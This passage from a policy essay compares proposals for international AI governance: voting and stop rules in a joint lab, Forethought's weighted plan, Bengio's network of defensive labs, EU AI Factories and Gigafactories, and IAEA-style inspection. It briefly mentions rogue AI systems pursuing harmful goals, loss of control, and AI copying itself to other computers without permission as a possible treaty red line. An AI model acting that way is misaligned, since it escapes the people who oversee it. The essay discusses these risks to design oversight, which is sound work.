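Suppose that a lab with 24 members and the same voting rule is training a model that shows signs of danger, and half of the members want to stop. Those 12 states can end the run if the lab needs a majority vote to continue, but they are one vote short if it needs a majority vote to stop. Whether training continues or stops by default can therefore matter as much as the voting rule. The danger might also develop faster than 24 governments could respond, so someone at the lab would need the authority to halt the run at once and leave the council to decide whether it should resume.

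The United States and China seem unlikely to accept one vote each, because countries with no frontier AI company could then outvote the two countries where most leading labs are based. The United States never had to accept a single vote at CERN because it didn't join. Large countries have often secured better terms in other organisations. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank weight their votes, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council have vetoes, according to *Lit review of some international organisations*.

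Forethought's international plan takes the weighted approach. It copies Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, and gives the United States 52% of the votes. The effect on a dangerous run would be very different from that of CERN's rule:

| Voting rule | If the run needs approval to continue | If the run continues until members order a stop |
|---|---|---|
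| One vote each, simple majority, 24 members | 12 states can stop it | 13 states can stop it |
| Forethought's plan, ordinary decision | The United States alone can stop it | The United States alone can stop it |
| Majority vote with vetoes for some members | Any veto holder can stop it | Any veto holder can keep it going |

Major decisions in Forethought's plan, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15%, so even with all of their support it would barely pass two-thirds. But the plan's list of major decisions doesn't include stopping a training run. The lab would set its general policy on when to build more capable models by a two-thirds vote, and unless that policy said otherwise, the other members could not vote down a run that the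 United States wanted.

The plan would also put kill switches for its data centres within reach of the leaders of every founding country. It describes US agreement to this as doubtful and suggests an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. If one founder did so, a dangerous run would slow down but might not stop.

China could join only as a non-founding member, buying from the 23% of shares left for latecomers, and it seems to have little reason to give up its own frontier work on those terms. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends limited foreign influence as necessary for a plan that Washington might accept and that would not become too bureaucratic. That may be realistic, but it gives up much of the protection against concentrated power that a group of governments is supposed to provide. The plan's author has become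 more hesitant about an international project since writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve the safety problem.

Making the lab easy to stop also has a drawback. Brundage warns that a country with a secret AI project could use its votes to delay the joint project while its own caught up. He suggests that people chosen by lot might make some of the decisions, because they would have no national or commercial stake in the result.

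### One target to guard

Supporters reply that a single project would be easier to secure and oversee than several competing ones. Inspectors would have only one set of models to understand, and governments could concentrate their best security on one project. The computers at the proposed MAGIC lab would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives.

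Forethought agrees that a trained model would probably be harder to steal from one well-defended project. However, a single project would also be a more valuable target, so it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to help more against weaker thieves than against China. It also thinks the US government could secure several projects if it chose to, which would remove much of the security advantage of having only one.

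Another difficulty is that some of the governments with the strongest motive to copy an international lab's work would be members of it. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise this conflict and suggest that many countries join the ban while few people take part in the most sensitive research. This would make leaks less likely, but countries whose scientists were kept out would have to trust other members' accounts of the work.

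Secrecy can also protect misconduct. MAGIC's staff would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, which could deter someone from reporting that managers had ignored a warning. Brundage wants strong protection for whistleblowers and as little secrecy as security allows, since outsiders who cannot see what a project is doing may assume the worst and race against it. Chatham House worries that large technology firms could gain undue influence over a public institute because they have more resources and expertise. CERN's mixed membership offers some protection, but under Forethought's plan a private contractor would build the AI, and the government overseers would depend on the contractor to explain what it had built.

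### Whether cooperation supplies the missing knowledge

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject even a lab with a perfect monopoly. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe. They compare a joint lab to an international group of alchemists, which can't turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can. They want humanity to build superhuman AI eventually, and in the meantime would invest in making adult humans more intelligent.

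The comparison is fair if safe superhuman AI is as far beyond today's methods as making gold was beyond the alchemists'. If the problem is hard but researchers are making progress on it, more time and better cooperation should help. The analogy illustrates the pessimistic view but gives no independent reason to hold it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the institute's leaders to lean towards approving research. A director might have to refuse thousands of proposals over several decades while scientists promised a cure for cancer. They point to Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger, where they argue another delay would have been embarrassing. Chernobyl's operators had attempted a safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the disastrous one in 1986, and NASA launched Challenger after three delays in quick succession.

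They admit they are less confident about institutions than about AI. Two disasters are not enough to tell how often managers give in to such pressure, because the tests and launches they rightly cancel attract far less attention. But such pressure is plausible, and it would be strong at a lab that governments had spent billions on and expected medical advances from.

MAGIC's rule that researchers must stop unless they can prove a design safe directly answers the objection that AI researchers are like alchemists. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the necessary knowledge is missing, a consortium that obeyed the rule would never get past matching existing models. The disagreement is then about whether the consortium would obey. It would be more likely to if each step had to be approved by people whose careers and budgets did not depend on the research going ahead.

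Defenders of a joint lab also argue that it would spread existing knowledge. Brundage points out that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one developer today, which may not have the most capable model. In a merged project they could work on every leading system, and outside scientists could study the strongest models without a public release. Hausenloy and colleagues are more cautious about sharing, because a method that got the same ability from a smaller, more controllable model could make the largest models much more powerful if it leaked. They would therefore vet results before sharing them, even with member countries. They also concede that several independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central lab.

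The other defence is that a joint lab would give the world more time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the time would come from banning everyone else from developing advanced AI, and that the lab would be the one dangerous exception to the ban. The best argument for the exception is that it might keep countries in the agreement for longer than a ban that offered them only safety. Under MAGIC, countries that gave up their own advanced AI would share in the lab's scientific discoveries and later in the economic gains. But the promise of those benefits would also make it harder for the lab's leaders to refuse to go ahead when development looked dangerous.

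## Networks, shared computing and inspection as alternatives

Most critics of a central lab still want governments to act together on AI. Some would link existing research centres, others would buy computers for outsiders to use, and others would set limits on AI and send inspectors to check compliance.

### Several research centres instead of one

The European Commission's chief scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI" in the form of a network. Their European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS) would give academic researchers a state-of-the-art facility spread over several places. Verhulst, in *Toward a Polycentric or Distributed Approach to Artificial Intelligence & Science*, finds the comparison with CERN flawed in some respects but praises the distributed design. He worries that a handful of companies will dominate AI as they dominated earlier digital markets. Researchers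 outside those companies struggle to get computing power, good data and suitable models, and he thinks a "polycentric" approach, one with many centres, would help with all three.

The best argument for a network may be that it can use data that has to stay where it is. A hospital that cannot legally send patient records to a laboratory abroad may still let researchers train a model on its own computers. Governments also avoid a fight over where to put a single laboratory, and scientists can still share their results by publishing them, as CERN's physicists do.

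Hoos and Irgens argue that a network would lose the critical mass that CERN gets from working in one place. Their view deserves some weight because they lead a confederation of laboratories and still want a single centre. The Centre for Future Generations supports them with examples from industry in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all combined dense groups of researchers with very large computers, and that DeepSeek's efficient models also needed expensive infrastructure.

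Those companies build frontier models, so their experience is weak evidence on whether a biologist who uses AI needs to work beside other AI users. The argument also combines two kinds of concentration, putting researchers near their computers and putting them near each other. Researchers can train models on distant machines, as the Brussels think tank CEPS points out, so a network need not lose much by having its computers elsewhere. It would lose more if the researchers themselves were scattered, so CFG's own design has a central hub for staff, with research programmes elsewhere.

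### Bengio's network of defensive labs

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a network with a much more dangerous task. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he wanted laboratories in several democracies to build AI that could defend people against "rogue" AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. The labs would be independent non-profits with mostly public funding, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool computing power and some of the money. The labs would share their defensive methods and any advances in AI capability with each other but keep them secret from the public.

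Bengio gives several reasons for having more than one lab. If one lab lost control of a system, the others would have AI of at least equal strength to oppose it. If democracy collapsed in one member country, its government would not have a monopoly on advanced AI to use against the others. Labs that tried different approaches and shared the results should also learn faster than a single lab.

This directly addresses the fear of concentrated power, but it depends on defenders being able to beat attackers of equal ability. They may not be able to, because some kinds of attack are easier than defence. An AI that helped someone release a new virus could do enormous harm while equally capable systems were still working on a vaccine. Sharing methods creates another weakness. Bengio accepts that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system is safe, so labs that shared a flawed method might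 all lose control in the same way.

The network would also have more places to guard than a single lab, and a thief would need to get into only one of them. Bengio's later essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), lists three catastrophic dangers: destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. His network would reduce the danger of concentrated power, but a leak could put dangerous tools in the hands of weak actors.

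Defensive AI also has to be stronger than the systems it opposes, so these labs would face the same shortage of chips and experienced engineers as a catch-up lab. Pooling computing power would help, but each lab would still need skilled staff. Bengio presents the network as a "Plan B" alongside regulation, because criminals, armies or careless companies might evade even good rules.

### What the EU is building

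The EU has concentrated on computers. EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU, participating countries and private members, buys supercomputers and gives outside users time on them. It oversees AI Factories, each of which combines a supercomputer with data, software and staff who help small companies and researchers use it. There were 19 AI Factories and 13 associated "Antennas" in July 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The EU and the host countries have put €10 billion into the AI Factories, according to CEPS's *The EU’s (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025).

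AI Gigafactories would be much larger. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000. Private consortia would build and run them. The Commission hopes to combine up to €10 billion of EU and national money with at least €20 billion from investors.

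Most of the EU's share is not yet certain. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, found in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the EU had committed only €1 billion and that another €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027.

No Gigafactory exists yet, and the timetable has already slipped. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders often wait until the end. The later delays are more informative. EuroHPC JU (2026) gave bidders in one of the two categories until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria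 para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that bidders in the other category now have until 30 December to prepare their offers. The Commission still plans to choose winners in early 2027 and expects the sites to start work within 18 months of selection.

By then the Gigafactories will be small by the standards of the leading companies. A Gigafactory with 100,000 chips of the type OpenAI uses at Abilene would have about a quarter of the computing power Abilene had in November 2026. Newer chips would narrow the gap, but the companies will be buying those too.

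Von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI", and the Commission has since described the Gigafactories and its AI for Science initiative as "akin" to one. Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They object that AI for Science is largely a set of research calls over the next few years, and that none of these programmes follows the CERN model. They want a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found a real centre instead. They are right that the Gigafactories differ from CERN, since CERN's member states own and run their laboratory, while private consortia would own most of a Gigafactory. But this shows only that the Commission chose a misleading name, and Europe might still need the computers.

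RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, comes closer to a research institute. The Commission announced it in its 2025 AI Continent Action Plan. One branch works on improving AI itself and another on applying it in fields such as medicine and climate science. The Centre for Future Generations wanted RAISE to have a central staff, freedom to pay competitive salaries and a large part of the public computing time at the Gigafactories. Its teams could use AI Factories and rented machines until the Gigafactories are ready. This proposal would give the public computers a clear purpose, but RAISE would need far more than a series of grants to become the institute it describes.

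ICAIN, the Swiss-led network, focuses on giving supercomputer access to researchers who could not otherwise afford it, particularly in poorer countries. It began at Davos in January 2024 with partners including the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. ICAIN avoids most objections to a central lab because it shares existing machines and doesn't try to build a leading model. For the same reason, it would do little to make Europe independent of American AI companies or to slow those companies down.

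### Who would use the machines

The AI Factories could plausibly serve smaller companies, safety researchers and auditors, the users that *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) recommended for EuroHPC's supercomputers. The paper found that EuroHPC had received 120 AI-related applications between 2021 and September 2023, only 30 of them for its larger allocations. It concluded that the machines were unlikely to help European companies train frontier models, because private firms had more computing power and firms such as Mistral could get it elsewhere. It also suggested giving the EU's AI Office its own computing budget for testing frontier models.

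Gigafactories need far more demand. Public authorities would promise to buy computing time once a site opened, rather than pay for construction directly. The EU's promise can cover at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match it. If both paid 17%, the public share would be about a third, and the owners would have to find other customers for the rest.

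Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (February 2026) describes two ways to fill a Gigafactory. One or two leading AI labs could rent most of it, or many smaller users could share it. Europe has too few large labs for the first option, so the second looks more realistic. If those smaller users don't appear, the sites could become what the researchers Renda and Kyosovska call "cathedrals in the desert", or their owners could lease the space to large foreign companies.

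The July tender made leasing to foreign companies easier. It lets large international cloud companies act as main customers, especially in the first phase, and the services they run at the sites may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Bidders that depend on a few big customers must have a plan to attract more European users over time. Open Future sees a tension because public money could support the companies whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce.

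CEPS doubts that the Commission has decided what its AI Factories and Gigafactories are for. Most AI Factories are near existing supercomputers rather than centres of AI research. That works for training, which people can do remotely, but it undermines the Commission's hope that talent will gather around them. The Commission also provisionally plans to use the Gigafactories for inference (running finished models for users), but CEPS warns that distant sites may respond too slowly for this. CEPS would prefer Europe to work on reliable and specialised systems, and to define which capabilities it needs before copying the scale of American companies.

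The worry about slow responses is probably less serious for now. Grimm points out in *Building liberal compute* that American companies already serve many European customers from the United States, because today's leading models are slow enough that the extra distance hardly matters. Distance could matter more for voice conversations and robots.

Grimm has a more basic objection to EU-run construction. A very large data centre needs one site, but in an institution that works by consensus, many members each want to host it. The data centre also needs a customer such as a frontier lab, and companies like Siemens and SAP do not need that much computing. Grimm wrote before the July tender, when the Gigafactories seemed to have stalled. The tender avoids the fight over a single site by allowing up to seven sites in at least seven countries, but none of them will be as large as one combined site.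 CEPS would rather build only where clean power is cheapest. Grimm's point about customers has held up better, since the rules now invite the large foreign companies that Europe was hoping to depend on less.

Grimm thinks Europe should welcome American AI companies, because the US government would find it harder to cut off European users if several companies ran their models in Europe. The US order of June 2026 makes this doubtful, because Anthropic would have had to defy its own government to keep serving Europeans, even from a European data centre.

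### Whether shared computing adds to the race

A shared computing facility would have no model of its own to promote, so it would not become another competitor, but its customers might. A site with 100,000 chips like those at Abilene, working at 40% of their peak speed, could perform about 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, it would pass the MAGIC proposal's limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours and reach the 10^27 limit in Forethought's later plan in about four months.

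One customer would need the whole site for those four months. That is implausible at an AI Factory because, according to Bas and Acelas, EuroHPC's access route for AI projects covered at most 20% of the time on its AI-equipped machines in 2024. It is more plausible at a Gigafactory, because a large company could rent most of the private share, and EuroHPC JU lists frontier training among the intended uses.

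AI Factories therefore mainly give more people access to modest capabilities, while Gigafactories could also help someone advance the frontier. Wider access is often the aim, and it is useful when the new users are hospitals or safety researchers. It also carries some risk, because removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less computing than training one. Governments could reduce the risks from both frontier training and misuse by writing limits on large training runs and checks on customers into the contracts. They have the most influence before construction, when investors still need the promise of public purchases.

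### Red lines first, inspectors second

Supporters of inspection want governments to start with a treaty that sets red lines, which are limits on AI capabilities or uses that no developer may cross. The treaty might forbid systems that can copy themselves to other computers without permission. Governments would then create a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards, carries out inspections and coordinates help in emergencies. The new body could count chips, visit large data centres and test models.

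Backers of an international inspection treaty prioritize it over a central lab because a lab can only make its own systems safer, whereas a treaty would cover every developer in the countries that joined. An inspectorate would also need fewer chips and engineers than a lab, and no company would have to merge with its rivals.

The idea already has some political support. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to define levels of risk they would treat as intolerable. China's premier, Li Qiang, has called for a red line that AI development must not cross. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both asked for a body like the IAEA. But none of these statements commits anyone to accepting inspectors, and the companies' promises are voluntary.

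Supporters argue that political agreement should come first because it gives experts a reason to work out the technical details. The ozone treaties fit this pattern: governments agreed on a general framework in 1985, set limits on harmful chemicals in 1987 and tightened them later. Nuclear history fits less well. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, 11 years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, so the inspectorate came before the most important red line. An AI inspectorate could likewise begin with modest duties and gain powers later.

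The nuclear case supports choosing inspection over an exclusive joint project. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all potentially dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA asked governments to give up much less, and both countries joined.

However, the same history shows how hard it is to inspect the leaders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty and open only the civilian sites they choose. Under an AI treaty on those terms, inspectors would visit countries that have no frontier developers, while the United States and China would be largely exempt. The US government has shown some willingness to set its own limits. A presidential order of June 2026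 directs the National Security Agency to define a threshold for dangerous hacking ability and share it confidentially with developers. International inspectors could not enforce that threshold unless they were allowed to see it.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles may be a better precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile sites because each wanted to check on the other. The United States and China might make a similar bargain if both feared losing control of AI, but a country that believed it was winning would have less reason to.

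AI is also harder to check than missiles. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show which model it is training, and a developer can copy a finished model to another site. The Centre for Future Generations suggests research on chips that report their location and record how people use them without revealing private data. These chips would make a treaty easier to enforce, but older chips would stay in use for years.

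Even a well-enforced treaty would not give a European hospital a backup model if the US government cut off access again. Governments that want inspection may therefore still have reasons to pay for shared computing.

| Alternative | Objections it meets | Objections it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Research network such as EDIRAS | Disputes over one site; concentrated power; secrecy, if researchers publish | Scattered researchers; no frontier model |
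| Bengio's defensive labs | Control by one government or company | Cost of reaching the frontier; leaks; shared flaws |
| Shared computing | Need for a large public research staff; another public competitor in the race | Uncertain demand; reliance on American chips; customers who push the frontier |
| Red lines and inspection | Cost of a lab; racing, if the leading countries join | Consent of the United States and China; difficulty of checking; reliance on foreign models |
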